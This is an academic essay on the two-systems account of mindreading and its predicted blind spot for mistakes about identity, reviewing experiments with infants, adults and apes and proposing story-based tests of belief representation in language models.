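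The timing is less of a problem than it looks, because participants discover the puppet's two colours before it moves again and could do most of the revising before the timed period starts. However, they may not realise that they need to until the man is about to act. The experiment also needs a short time limit, because if people had longer to think, the flexible system could guide their eyes too.

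The direction of the error doesn't distinguish the two explanations either. The man last encountered the puppet as it went into the second box, so someone who tracks registrations should expect him to search there. But the puppet really is in the second box, so an overloaded participant who falls back on her own knowledge will also look there.

A matched control of the kind Butterfill recommended would add the same revision to a location task. Participants would again see a red puppet go into the first box and learn that the man saw blue, but he would leave before the puppet moved to the second box. They would have to revise what he saw and what he wants, but he wouldn't be mistaken about the number of puppets. If they looked at the first box here but not in the original task, revision alone couldn't explain the original result.

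Jacob made a related criticism of a later experiment, in which a man on the far side of a picture saw a duck where the participants saw a rabbit. In *Another look at the two-systems model of mindreading* (2014), he argues that the spoken question was easier than the gaze measure. To say that the man would reach for bread, participants only had to work out that he saw a duck and remember that ducks eat bread. To look at the bread in advance, they also had to remember which side it was on. If they imagined the duck from the man's side, its bill would point towards the carrots, which might draw their eyes the wrong way. The experimenters had made the new task as complex as the puppet task, but the spoken and gaze responses still made different demands.

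Thompson (2014), in *Signature Limits in Mindreading Systems*, objects more generally that even a carefully constructed two-systems account has trouble defining its systems by their limits, especially in infancy. Infants are difficult partly because researchers can't compare an infant's quick response with her considered answer, as they can with adults. Two-systems theorists reply that if infants' looking and adults' quick responses show the same unusual limit, that is a reason to attribute both to the same process. But this reply depends on the limit being unusual, and a general shortage of memory is not an unusual limit.

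### When success is ambiguous

Task demands make failure hard to interpret, and the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"* that success is hard to interpret too. He considers the two experiments that Butterfill and Apperly proposed for infants, one with a two-faced puppet and one with two identical balls.

An infant might treat the puppet's faces as two objects stuck together. The infant could then expect the woman to reach behind the screen because the woman has not registered that the two always move together. With the balls, the infant might represent the woman as registering that the set behind the screen has one member, when it has two. In both cases, the infant would give the right response without ascribing a belief about identity.

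Butterfill and Apperly are vulnerable to this because they let registration cover many kinds of property. If a jay can represent its rival as registering types of food, it is hard to say why an infant couldn't represent someone as registering a number of balls. Researchers could test separately whether infants take the turning puppet for one object or two, though Zawidzki doubts that behaviour can reveal how infants divide up the world. The ball experiment seems more vulnerable to his objection, because the number of things in a place is a fairly ordinary property and infants are sensitive to small numbers.

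Zawidzki also questions the difference between tracking and representing. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of content, what a state represents depends on why creatures have it. If Sinéad's responses to foul smells exist because they protected her ancestors from toxins, they represent toxicity after all. Without a theory that rules this out, representing beliefs might just be tracking them in a wide range of situations. Both views would then predict the same gradual improvement in childhood. Butterfill replies that they still predict different errors along the way. The argument therefore depends again on finding a well-matched task.

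### Too demanding, or only behaviour reading?

Other critics doubt that registration can be both simple and useful. If an agent registers only what she has encountered, the model looks like a set of rules about behaviour, which is the worry behind Spaulding's *Commentary on "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"*. But if she can also register things by being told about them or by causing them, infants need general knowledge to work out what she registers, and attributing registrations starts to look as demanding as attributing beliefs.

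John Michael asked in the Brains symposium whether any limits remained on how an agent could come to register something. On Butterfill's account, the model stays simple because a person can register only a narrow range of things. This preserves the limit on identity but doesn't explain how infants work out, quickly and with little effort, what someone has learned from a conversation.

Butterfill gave up one argument for calling the model a theory of mind. The 2013 paper had relied on registration being an intervening variable, something that connects what an agent has encountered with what she does. Zawidzki questioned whether this was enough to make registration mental, and Butterfill conceded that it wasn't. For instance, what an animal has eaten can connect its earlier and later behaviour without being a state of mind.

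Cameron Buckner suggested a better way to tell the two apart. Someone who represents a state behind the visible cues should be able to learn new cues for it. An experiment on 18-month-olds comes close to testing this. Some infants tried on an opaque blindfold, and others tried on a trick one they could see through. They then watched an agent wear the same blindfold while an object moved. Only infants who had tried the opaque one seemed to expect her to have a false belief. If the infants were following a fixed rule about covered eyes, both groups should have responded alike. The result favours something richer than such a rule, though it doesn't distinguish registration from belief.

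### Cooperating systems and mental files

Christensen and Michael, in *From Two Systems to a Multi-Systems Architecture for Mindreading*, use this experiment and similar ones to argue for a position between the two views. They agree with Apperly and Butterfill that several systems contribute to mindreading and that infants probably don't represent beliefs as adults do. But they think the systems cooperate and share information instead of working largely in parallel. In one of their examples, a ball rolls from one end of a balance beam to the other behind an agent's back. Infants seem to expect the agent to know where the ball is if she tilted the beam herself, and this expectation requires some understanding of what tilting does.

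Christensen and Michael think that infants build schemas, or general patterns of how events unfold, and use them to form simple models of what is happening. They predict that knowledge and goals will influence even fast mindreading. If this extends to identity, people with a good schema for twins or disguises should anticipate identity mistakes quickly, and people without one should struggle to. Butterfill and Apperly can accept a growing role for general knowledge as long as the limit on identity remains. Fast success with disguises might therefore count against their view, but improvement on location tasks wouldn't.

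Josef Perner and his colleagues explain aspectuality with mental files. A file collects what someone knows about one object. People who don't know that Clark Kent is Superman have a file for each, and when they find out, they link the files so that information can pass between them. An observer who understands Lois's mistake has linked files for the man and also keeps two unlinked files on Lois's behalf. These are connected to the observer's own files, so the observer knows which man they are about.

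On this account, children under about four fail spoken false-belief tasks because they have trouble linking files. They struggle for the same reason with statements of identity and with giving a second name for something they have just called a rabbit. The account predicts that these difficulties fade at around the same age. It also allows for a later problem, in which a child links Lois's files to her own but loses track of whether Lois's are linked to each other. Such a child would pass the task with Maxi's chocolate but still make errors about identity.

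The two accounts needn't conflict, since Butterfill's conjecture is about what infants represent about other people, not how they store it. Infants might track registrations by keeping unlinked files for each person. The accounts differ more over the source of the limit. On Perner's account, someone who has difficulty with other people's identity mistakes should also have difficulty linking their own files, whereas on Butterfill's, infants can understand identity themselves and still be unable to represent someone else's mistake about it.

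### Where the predictions differ

The one-system view predicts that identity errors will shrink as researchers remove steps from the task, and that location tasks will become equally hard if researchers add the same steps to them. The two-systems view predicts that quick responses will still be wrong on the simplest possible identity task, even when people pass an equally demanding location task.

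A third box would help to distinguish the errors. Suppose the man sees the two-coloured puppet showing blue as it enters the first box and red as it enters the second, and doesn't see it move to the third. Someone who represents his beliefs should expect him to look for the blue puppet in the first box. Someone who tracks registrations should expect him to look in the second, where he last encountered it. Someone who falls back on her own knowledge will look at the third. One-system theorists could still say that a participant who chose the second box had worked out the easier belief about location and run out of time for the rest. The experiment would therefore also need a control with the same number of steps.

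If revision is the obstacle, practice with many two-coloured puppets should also help people learn to anticipate the man's mistake quickly. Christensen and Michael would expect the same from anyone who acquired the right schema. On the two-systems view, people could learn a shortcut for these particular puppets, but their quick responses should fail again when the mistake involves something new, such as two identical balls or a woman with two names.

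## Do infants, adults and apes make the predicted errors?

Evidence supports the two-systems view only if the same kind of quick response is right when someone is mistaken about where something is and wrong when someone thinks one thing is two.

### The two-coloured robot

The experiment that Jacob criticised comes closest to this pattern. In *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, Low and Watts (2013) showed films to 16 three-year-olds, 16 four-year-olds and 20 university students. The two-coloured puppet was a toy robot dog. In the warm-up scenes, a man reached through one of two windows for the blue version of an object, such as a boat or a car, and never the red one. For some participants, the colours were reversed. Just before he reached, both windows lit up and a beep sounded. By the third scene, every participant looked at the correct window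 before he reached, so Low and Watts could treat the first look after the beep as a prediction.

The same people watched a film in which an object changed location. A monkey puppet put a ball in a box. A phone rang, and while a woman had her back turned to answer it, the monkey moved the ball to another box. After each film, the experimenter asked which box the actor would look in. The table gives the percentage of each group who answered correctly.

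| Group | Location: first look | Location: answer | Identity: first look | Identity: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year-olds | 94% | 31% | 6% | 13% |
| Four-year-olds | 100% | 75% | 6% | 56% |
| Adults | 90% | 100% | 25% | 95% |

In the identity film, only 1 of the 16 children in each age group and 5 of the 20 adults looked at the right box. If they had been guessing, about half would have done so. Most participants seem to have expected the man to go to the box with the robot in it. Fourteen of the adults looked at that box first and then said, correctly, that he would try the other box.

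Low and Watts think the one-system view has trouble explaining this. Three-year-olds tended to look in the right place for the ball and then give the wrong answer, which makes sense if answering is harder than looking. But adults did the opposite with the robot, and they have the self-control that three-year-olds lack. A one-system theorist can still reply, as Jacob does, that this film makes unusual demands on the timed look.

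The study itself has two weaknesses. Low and Watts write that four-year-olds had no difficulty predicting the man's action in words, but only 9 of the 16 children (56%) predicted it correctly, and guessing between the two boxes would give 8 on average. Only the adults clearly solved the problem when they had time. The study also had no version in which the man knew that the robot had two colours, so it is hard to tell whether participants were keeping track of the man at all in this film or just looking at the box where the robot was.

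Low and colleagues describe a later version that deals with part of Jacob's objection. In it, the robot showed both its colours in the first box, before it moved. Adults knew from the start that the man would see a different colour from the one they saw, so they didn't have to revise their view of what he had seen. They still looked at the wrong box, though they named the right one. Revision is therefore unlikely to explain the whole error. However, participants still had to work out that the man would think there were two robots, a step the film about the ball didn't require.

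### Ducks, misleading objects and reaction times

Low, Drummond, Walmsley and Wang (2014) replaced the robot with a picture that looks like a duck one way up and a rabbit the other way up. They tested 128 participants across two experiments. Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults correctly anticipated an agent's action with their gaze when he was wrong about a location, but not when his action depended on which animal he saw. In the second experiment, children had trouble anticipating what a competitor would do when they and the competitor found different things desirable.

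Mozuraitis, Chambers and Daneman (2015) recorded adults' eye movements as they listened to a speaker's instructions. The listeners favoured objects that the speaker could also see, so they took some account of her view. But some objects looked like something else, and the speaker didn't know what they really were. Listeners looked at these objects even when her ignorance meant she couldn't plausibly have been talking about them.

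Low and colleagues count this as support for the limit, but it isn't clear that the minimal model predicts it. Registration can cover mistakes about what type of thing an object is. A listener who recorded that the speaker registers a sponge as a rock could have ruled out that object when she asked for a sponge. So either the efficient system records less than the model allows, or people find misleading objects difficult for some other reason. The second possibility would also cast doubt on the robot results.

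Edwards and Low used a measure that doesn't depend on eye movements: how quickly adults decided whether an actor with a false belief would reach for an object. The prediction was that responses would speed up appropriately when the belief was about location, but not when the task involved identity. In his lecture notes *Signature Limits*, Butterfill urges caution about the results and says Edwards and Low did too. A difference in average reaction times shows that people distinguished the actions in some way, but not that they classified them correctly, and the minimal model concerns which predictions people get right.

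### Toddlers who help

Fizke, Butterfill and colleagues (2017), in *Are There Signature Limits in Early Theory of Mind?*, watched what toddlers did when somebody needed help, whereas the studies above all timed a look or a response. Their first experiment tested 67 children with an average age of 31 months. In the location version, a puppet called Susi left a toy in one of two boxes, and an experimenter moved it to the other box, either while Susi was away or in front of her. Susi then struggled to open the box where she had left the toy. If she hadn't seen the move, she was presumably after her toy, and a helpful child might open the other box for her. If she had seen it, she must have wanted the original box open for some other reason.

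The identity version used a soft toy rabbit that became a carrot when turned inside out. Susi left the rabbit in a box, and the experimenter turned it into a carrot, with or without her watching. As Susi watched, the experimenter took the carrot out and put it down about a metre away. Susi then tried to open the box. If she didn't know that the rabbit was the carrot, she would think the rabbit was still inside, and the child could help by handing her the carrot.

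In the location version, children responded differently depending on what Susi had seen (p = 0.037, one-tailed), but in the identity version the difference was not significant (p = 0.166). A second experiment, with 137 children averaging 26 months, matched the two versions more closely. For example, the location version now involved two toys, to make the memory demands more similar. The results were much the same, with p = 0.018 for location and 0.207 for identity.

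Fizke and colleagues acknowledge that these findings "are not particularly strong or unambiguous". A p-value of 0.166 doesn't show there was no difference, particularly with only about 16 children in each condition. Even in the larger experiment, only 48 children gave a clear response in each version. The theory predicts that the effect of Susi's belief will be smaller for identity than for location, and a significant result alongside a non-significant one doesn't establish that. When Fizke and colleagues compared the two false-belief conditions directly, they found a difference in the first experiment but not in the second.

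There was also no single correct way to help. A child who opens the box that Susi is pulling at has done nothing wrong. Giving someone a carrot when she wants a rabbit doesn't help much unless the child also explains what happened to the rabbit. Fizke and colleagues doubt that this overwhelmed the children, since pointing at the toy would have counted as success. They also consider whether a child might see the toy as a carrot with a rabbit hidden inside. The task would then be about location after all, but the children should have done as well on it as on the other version.

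### Infants who seem to pass

Supporters of the one-system view cite several experiments in which infants seem to track beliefs about identity. The best known is Scott and Baillargeon's study with two penguins, which Butterfill and Apperly think infants could pass by tracking types. Both penguins were present throughout that study, so Low and Watts used a single robot, partly to rule out this explanation. Fizke and colleagues add that nobody had checked whether older children and adults understand the penguin scenes as the researchers intended, and mention unpublished evidence that adults don't.

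A study by Scott, Richman and Baillargeon (2015) is harder to explain away. Seventeen-month-old infants saw that a woman preferred rattling toys to silent ones. While she was away, a thief took a rattling toy and left a silent one in its place. The infants looked longer when the silent toy didn't resemble the stolen one than when it did, as if they expected a thief to choose a substitute that would fool the owner. The pattern disappeared if the owner was going to shake the toy when she came back.

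Low and colleagues reply that this would make the thief strikingly inept. The thief could have taken a toy from a closed box that held at least three rattling ones, but instead played a trick that the owner would discover the next time she shook the toy, when she would have only one suspect. This isn't very convincing, since people do make bad plans, and the infants seemed to care about whether the owner would shake the toy. Their stronger argument is that the conditions also differed in things unrelated to the thief's mind, such as how often toys that looked like the one in the final scene had rattled, and infants might have responded to those differences.

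Infants might pass by tracking types here too, since the owner only has to take the substitute for a toy that rattles, which is a mistake about a property. But the thief would still intend to change what the owner registers, and registration does not allow for one mental state inside another. If the original interpretation of the study is right, it is therefore a problem for the minimal model whether or not infants are tracking types.

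Buttelmann and colleagues reported success in 18-month-olds in 2015, using what they called an unexpected-identity task, and Buttelmann and Kovács reported success in 14-month-olds in 2019. "Identity" in titles like these can mean what type of object something is, so the word alone doesn't show that the infants went beyond registration. Fizke and colleagues object that the 2015 study, like the penguin and rattling-toy studies, relied on a single scenario that left room for simpler explanations.

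### What someone sees and how it looks to them

The evidence on visual perspective is stronger for Level 1 than for Level 2. Low and colleagues cite a follow-up to Samson and colleagues' disc-counting study in which the figure's view interfered only if participants believed the figure could see. This suggests that the direction the figure faced was not enough to cause the interference. *Spontaneous attribution of underspecified belief of social partners facilitates processing shared information* (Hegedüs and Király, 2022) reports a related effect in 53 adults, who judged whether a rotating box contained an object. Participants were faster when a woman on the screen had already had a view into the box, even though they didn't yet know what she had seen.

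Surtees, Butterfill and Apperly (2012) found no similar interference in children or adults with numerals such as 6 and 9. *Do toddlers reason about other people's experiences of objects?* (Woo, Chisholm and Spelke, 2024) also reports a limit in toddlers' reasoning about how an object seems to someone else.

But Elekes and colleagues did find interference with numerals, as long as participants thought their partner was doing the same task. Hegedüs and Király cite evidence of spontaneous Level 2 perspective-taking in both eight-year-olds and adults, and regard it as a problem for the two-systems view. Whether it is a problem depends on how that view explains spontaneous judgments. An effect that depends on what the partner is doing isn't automatic in Low and colleagues' sense, so they can attribute it to the flexible system working quickly.

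This reply is reasonable, but if a quick response counts as automatic when it shows the limit and as merely spontaneous when it doesn't, no result could count against the theory. Defenders of the theory need a way to tell in advance which system a response comes from, and Butterfill admits in his lecture notes that they mostly lack one. Of the four measures he lists (looking ahead, looking time, helping and reaction time), he thinks only looking time has been shown to reflect automatic processes in false-belief tasks, and only sometimes. He also asks why the limit should appear in helping at all if helping isn't purely automatic.

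### Absent objects and other people's goals

Registration also doesn't easily capture beliefs that something is absent. Kovács, Kühn and colleagues (2014), in *Are All Beliefs Equal?*, found a sign of this in the brain. Fifteen adults in a scanner watched films in which a ball rolled behind a screen and sometimes left again, while an onlooker came and went. They only had to report whether the ball was there at the end. The right temporo-parietal junction, a region that is active when people reason about minds, responded more when the onlooker wrongly thought the ball was behind the screen than in any other condition. It showed no such increase when he wrongly thought the ball was gone.

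This fits the minimal model, but Kovács and colleagues give other possible explanations. People might track only beliefs that tell them where someone will reach, or fail to track a belief when they have a strong competing belief of their own. Fifteen people is also a small sample for an effect of this size (p = 0.036 for the interaction).

Lages and Scheel tested whether quick looks can track a belief about someone else's goal, which they think registration rules out. They showed 45 adults a card game in which one player secretly chose a suit to collect and the other had to identify it. When the first player bluffed by picking up cards of the wrong suit, participants' first looks suggested that they expected the second player to be fooled. However, participants could have made the same prediction without representing one player's belief about the other's goal, simply by expecting the second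 player to go for whatever suit the first had been collecting.

### When children can say it

On the two-systems view, children who answer questions about false beliefs by representing beliefs as such should also be able to answer questions about aspectuality. For a long time, the evidence suggested that they couldn't. In experiments that Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson published in 1998, children learned that an object that looked like a dice was also an eraser. A puppet saw the dice but never found out that it was an eraser. Children who could say that the puppet didn't know the dice was an eraser often still said that he knew there was an eraser in the box, or that he would look there for one. Several other studies found that children could answer such questions only some years after they passed standard false-belief tasks.

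The two-systems view has to explain this long delay. If four-year-olds have a concept of belief, why would they treat the puppet's knowledge as if it were about the object under any description? Rakoczy and his colleagues argue that the tasks were too complicated, and in 2015 they published simpler ones that used the reversible rabbit. The protagonist saw a carrot go into the first box. While she was away, someone turned it into a rabbit and put it back. She then watched the rabbit move to the second box, and the experimenter asked the children where she would look for the carrot. Four-year-olds answered correctly, and children who did well on this task also tended to do well on the standard one. They did equally well with new materials that couldn't be seen as one object hiding another, such as a single character who was both Susi and the doctor.

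So the two abilities may develop together after all, at about age four. But children could answer the carrot question correctly without understanding that the protagonist had taken one thing for two, just by remembering that she last saw something called a carrot in the first box. The eraser task is less open to this shortcut, because children have to notice what the puppet doesn't know about an object he has seen. The results may therefore differ because the tasks place different demands on children's understanding as well as their memory.

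### Apes

In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues recorded where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked while watching films. In the films, a person searched for someone in an ape costume, who had moved without the searcher seeing. The apes tended to look first at where the searcher wrongly believed the costumed figure was. Some researchers take this to show that apes understand false beliefs, but Horschler and colleagues (2020) questioned whether such results show that primates represent beliefs at all.

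The mistake in the films was about location, so an ape could have predicted the search from registrations. Lages and Scheel report that great apes seem capable of Level 1 perspective-taking but fail Level 2 tasks, as the minimal model predicts. This is weak evidence for the model because apes, unlike adults, can't give a considered answer for comparison, so a failure might equally mean that the task confused them.

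### Does the easy half replicate?

The argument from errors also depends on success in the location task, which is now in doubt. Low and Watts took their film about the ball from a 2007 study by Southgate, Senju and Csibra, who had reported that 25-month-olds look ahead to where a person falsely believes an object is. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to find the effect in 48 two- and three-year-olds, and then again in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months.

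*A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* tested 160 infants. The infants didn't anticipate the person's actions in line with her beliefs, and there was little sign that they anticipated her actions at all. Even in the second trial, only 54% of those who could be included looked ahead to the right place. These failures don't directly contradict Low and Watts, whose youngest participants were three years old and nearly all looked in the right place. But some attempts with older children and adults have also failed.

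ManyBabies is a consortium of infant researchers whose laboratories run the same experiment together to settle disputes like this. Its second project first tested whether people distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't, which is a simpler question than whether they track false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. In the films, a bear chased a mouse through a forked tunnel. The mouse came out, hid in one box and then switched to the other. The bear either watched the switch or missed all of the hiding. When the bear went into the tunnel, the researchers measured how long participants looked at each exit.

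*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript. The manuscript's estimates imply that adults spent about 58% of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it didn't. They seemed to expect an ignorant bear to go the wrong way. Someone using Butterfill and Apperly's third principle would expect this, because an agent who doesn't correctly register an object shouldn't succeed in reaching it. Someone using a rule that ignorant people make mistakes would expect it too.

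For toddlers, the equivalent figures were about 56% and 66%. They looked towards the mouse in both conditions, but more when the bear was ignorant, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers offer two guesses to test later. The films may have been too complicated: while the mouse changed boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals about twice as often as toddlers did, so toddlers may have missed what the bear saw. Or toddlers may have expected the mouse to give the bear a hint. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) list the project among several ManyBabies studies with null or reversed results, and warn that larger samples don't settle what an infant's look means.

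Other methods still suggest that toddlers track beliefs about location. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports that toddlers preferred a character who opened the box where somebody's favourite toy used to be over one who opened the box where it was now, if the first character hadn't seen the toy move. The toddlers seemed to judge characters by their intentions. The helping studies found something similar, though with small samples.

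### How far the limit can be trusted

The best-supported of these results are that adults quickly take account of what other people can see, and that they can work out the effects of an identity mistake when they have time. The claim that quick responses fail on identity is based on a handful of studies, many of them by researchers who helped develop the two-systems view, and most comparisons involved a few dozen people. The results mostly agree, and the early-reveal version of the robot film answers one serious objection. But the toddler studies are inconclusive, and the adult studies still lack a location task that matches the robot film step for step. The ManyBabies project hasn't yet tested false beliefs, including those about identity.

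This makes the limit less useful as a measure than the limit of about three items is for number. Researchers found the number limit by varying the quantities and seeing where success stopped, but an identity task usually has one right answer and one wrong one, and people can reach the wrong one in several ways. Researchers also can't check the measure against a person known to use registrations, because the experiments were meant to find out whether anyone does.

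These doubts are about people, so they don't affect the argument that a record of registrations can't capture identity mistakes. A well-matched pair of tasks can still be evidence against the use of such a record if quick responses on the identity task are correct. Failure on that task is much harder to interpret, and the experiments on people haven't yet made it easier.

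## How error patterns could show what a language model represents

An animal's success on a task may not show how it succeeded. A crow that solves a puzzle may understand what causes what, or it may have stumbled on a movement that brought food and repeated it. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues, in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences* (2022), call this a many-to-one mapping problem, because many cognitive processes can lead to the same behaviour. The usual approach, which they call success-testing, checks whether an animal or machine can solve a problem. Their alternative, signature-testing, looks for the errors, biases and other patterns that different processes would produce. Taylor had already argued for this approach in a conference talk, *The signature testing approach to the evolution of intelligence* (2015), saying that a century of success-testing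 had brought much debate and little progress.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, give an example of passing a test that is weak evidence of the ability being tested. Psychologists sometimes put a red mark on an animal's forehead and place the animal in front of a mirror. If it touches its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could make a robot pass this test by programming it to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. But the robot would presumably do the same on seeing a red dot on somebody else's forehead, and that mistake would show that it was responding to the dot rather than recognising itself.

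Shared mistakes can also support a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* describes Peter Battaglia and colleagues' computer model of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. The model reproduces people's illusions and biases as well as their correct judgments. This is better evidence that people do something similar than if the model matched only their correct judgments, which any good method would do.

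Razavi, in *Old ideas, new twist*, questions whether signature-testing is much of an advance, arguing that some of the better studies of mindreading in animals, such as the 2016 study that used films of a searcher and a figure in an ape costume, already narrowed down the possible explanations in this way. Razavi also doubts that the method can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem. No finite set of errors is compatible with only one explanation, but the method can still be useful if it rules out explanations that a score leaves open. How many it rules out depends on the errors.

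### Why the limit should hold for machines

Most signature limits have to be discovered by experiment. For example, the idea of a mental file doesn't imply that infants would keep about three of them. The limit on identity, however, follows from what a registration is, and the argument for it doesn't rely on facts about brains, infancy or eyesight. If the argument is sound, it applies to any system that predicts people's actions from registrations alone, including a neural network that has only processed text.

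*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from computer science, makes the same kind of argument about a different limit. It treats a theory of mind as a small programming language for describing people. Its example is memo, a real language with commands such as "knows" and "thinks". "Thinks" builds a separate model of the world for a character, which can differ from the real world, while "knows" only points to a fact in the observer's own model.

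Chandra and colleagues then describe a simpler language, memo-junior, which lacks "thinks". Suppose a sweet box contains a pencil, and a friend who hasn't looked inside has to guess what is in it. In memo-junior, a programmer can at best say that the friend knows the contents, so the program predicts that she will guess a pencil. Three-year-olds make the same mistake. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the language can't express the friend's mistaken belief. Chandra and colleagues suggest that researchers could describe AI systems' theories of mind this way too, and test the resulting predictions.

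A language for registrations would fall between memo-junior and memo. It could express that Maxi last encountered his chocolate in the cupboard, although the chocolate is now in the drawer. But its entries for Clark Kent and Superman would both point to the same man.

### Kim, Dana and the Fox

To apply this to a language model, researchers need a story in which registration and belief lead to different actions. Stories about Superman are a poor choice because a model will have met many discussions of what Lois Lane doesn't know. An invented story could go like this:

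> Dana is also the Fox, an artist who appears in public only in a mask. She has told only Leo this. In the morning, Kim says goodbye to Dana at Dana's home. An hour later, Kim sees the Fox go into a warehouse. Kim notices that she still has Dana's keys and sets off to return them. Where does Kim go?

Kim has no reason to connect Dana with the warehouse, so she should go to Dana's home. But the woman she saw going into the warehouse was Dana, so that is where Kim last encountered her. A system that uses registrations should then predict that Kim will go to the warehouse.

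The comparison requires two other versions of the story. In one, Dana has told only Kim that she is the Fox. This changes a single name in the text, and Kim should go to the warehouse. In the other, Dana has told only Leo, as before, but she goes into the warehouse while Kim is on a train, so Kim should go to Dana's home. This is an ordinary unseen move like the one in Maxi's story, except that a person moves instead of an object.

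The table gives the predictions of four hypotheses about how a model answers.

| Hypothesis | Unseen move | Kim doesn't know that Dana is the Fox | Kim knows that Dana is the Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying reality | New place (warehouse) | Warehouse | Warehouse |
| Registration | Old place (home) | Warehouse | Warehouse |
| Registration keyed to names | Old place (home) | Home | Home |
| Belief as such | Old place (home) | Home | Warehouse |

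These predictions are an argument, not a finding. They follow from the definitions and don't depend on how any model has performed.

A model that copies reality ignores Kim's point of view and gives Dana's actual location, as a program in memo-junior would. A model that uses registrations answers the unseen-move version correctly, but it treats the other two versions alike because Kim's latest encounter with Dana is the same in both. A model with registrations keyed to names has one record linking Kim to the words "Dana" and "home" and another linking her to "the Fox" and "warehouse", so it looks up "Dana" and answers "home" every time. Only a model that represents Kim's belief as such should change its answer when Kim learns Dana's secret.

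A total score can't distinguish the second hypothesis from the third, because both predict two correct answers out of three, or 67%. But one predicts an error when Kim is ignorant, and the other predicts an error when she is informed.

The unseen move distinguishes a model that copies reality from one that tracks registration. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) point out that someone can get a question about another mind wrong either by not modelling that mind at all or by modelling it and then reasoning badly. When Kim is ignorant, the wrong answer "warehouse" could come from either failure. If the same model correctly sends Kim to Dana's home after an unseen move, it is at least taking some account of what Kim has and hasn't seen.

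A model could also answer "home" because it has missed that Dana is the Fox, much like an infant who doesn't grasp identity. Asking the model where Dana is now would check for this. If it doesn't say the warehouse, its answer about Kim shows nothing about how it handles other people's mistakes about identity.

The choice of places needs care too. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and someone moves it to the bedroom. A model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen only because forks are usually in kitchens. People are also often at home, and keys are usually kept there, so in half of the stories Kim should leave Dana at the warehouse and then see the Fox enter a house.

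### Records that are too fine-grained

Registration keyed to names deserves its own row because of how language models process a story. An infant watching a two-faced puppet sees one thing move around, and she may keep track of the puppet but not of how it looks to anyone else. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. "Dana" and "the Fox" consist of different tokens, and the model has to use the rest of the story to connect them. If it doesn't connect them when it predicts what Kim will do, it will treat Dana and the Fox as two people in that prediction, whether or not Kim thinks they are.

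The proof of the limit doesn't apply to a record of this kind. Dana and the Fox are the same woman, but "Dana" and "Fox" are different words, so Kim can have a relation to one word without having it to the other. The limit applies to anything that uses registration, but a language model might use something very similar that isn't subject to the limit.

This is why the test needs the version in which Kim is informed. Without it, a model that only looked up the last place mentioned with the word "Dana" would seem to understand Kim's mistake, and would even do better than a model that had worked out that Dana and the Fox are the same person and updated its record accordingly.

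The difference also shows in when a model merges its entries for the two names. If it merges them for everyone as soon as the story says that Dana is the Fox, its records work like registrations. If it never merges them, they are keyed to names. To get all three versions right, it has to merge them for the characters who know and keep them separate for those who don't. In Perner's account, people do this by linking mental files or keeping them unlinked. A model that could merge or separate entries correctly for any character and any pair of names would have much of what representing a belief as such requires. However, a narrow rule about who has heard a secret could also produce the right answers in this story.

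*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives an example of how tokens can mislead researchers about what a model can do. Language models have made surprising mistakes when adding large numbers, possibly because a model may process "100" as one token but split a longer number in awkward places. Models did much better when researchers reduced this problem, so the mistakes may not show that they lack a basic ability to handle quantities. The paper compares this with early tests in which dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward because the container that had carried it distracted them. In identity tasks, an unusual way of processing the story could also produce or hide mistakes, whatever the model represents about minds.

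Earlier work suggests that it can be hard for models to learn when one expression may replace another. For *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas, in which each expression had the same value wherever it appeared. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal states, whether two new formulas had the same value. For a model built like GPT-2, the classifier was right 98.8% of the time. When the researchers changed the language so that an expression's value could depend on its context, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

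English is like the second language in this respect. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" are interchangeable in most sentences, but apparently not after "Lois believes that". Wu and colleagues found no good sign that GPT-2 itself or BERT, a Google model from the same period, represented this difference. Both models are tiny by current standards. The study also looked at whether sentences mean the same thing, whereas the question about Kim is what a person will do.

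### Two people taken for one, and other variations

If a model's answers in the story about Dana come from registrations, or from records keyed to names, the same explanation should hold for the opposite mistake, taking two people for one. Suppose Dana and Ravi share the role of the Fox, with Dana wearing the mask before noon and Ravi wearing it afterwards. Dana has told only Leo about this. At eleven, Kim sees the Fox drop a glove and go into the warehouse. At one, she sees the Fox go into the station. Kim picks up the glove and sets off to return it.

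Kim thinks there is only one Fox, so she should go to the station. If Dana has told her about the arrangement, she should go to the warehouse instead. A model that uses registrations keeps separate records for Dana and Ravi. Since the glove is Dana's, the model should answer "warehouse" in both cases. A model that keeps records by name has a single entry for "the Fox", whom Kim last saw at the station, so it should answer "station" in both cases.

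This variation also guards against mistaking a habit of choosing the first or last place in the story for the use of names or registrations. A model that always chose the first place would seem to use names in the story about the keys and registrations in the story about the glove, but a single explanation has to fit its answers to both stories.

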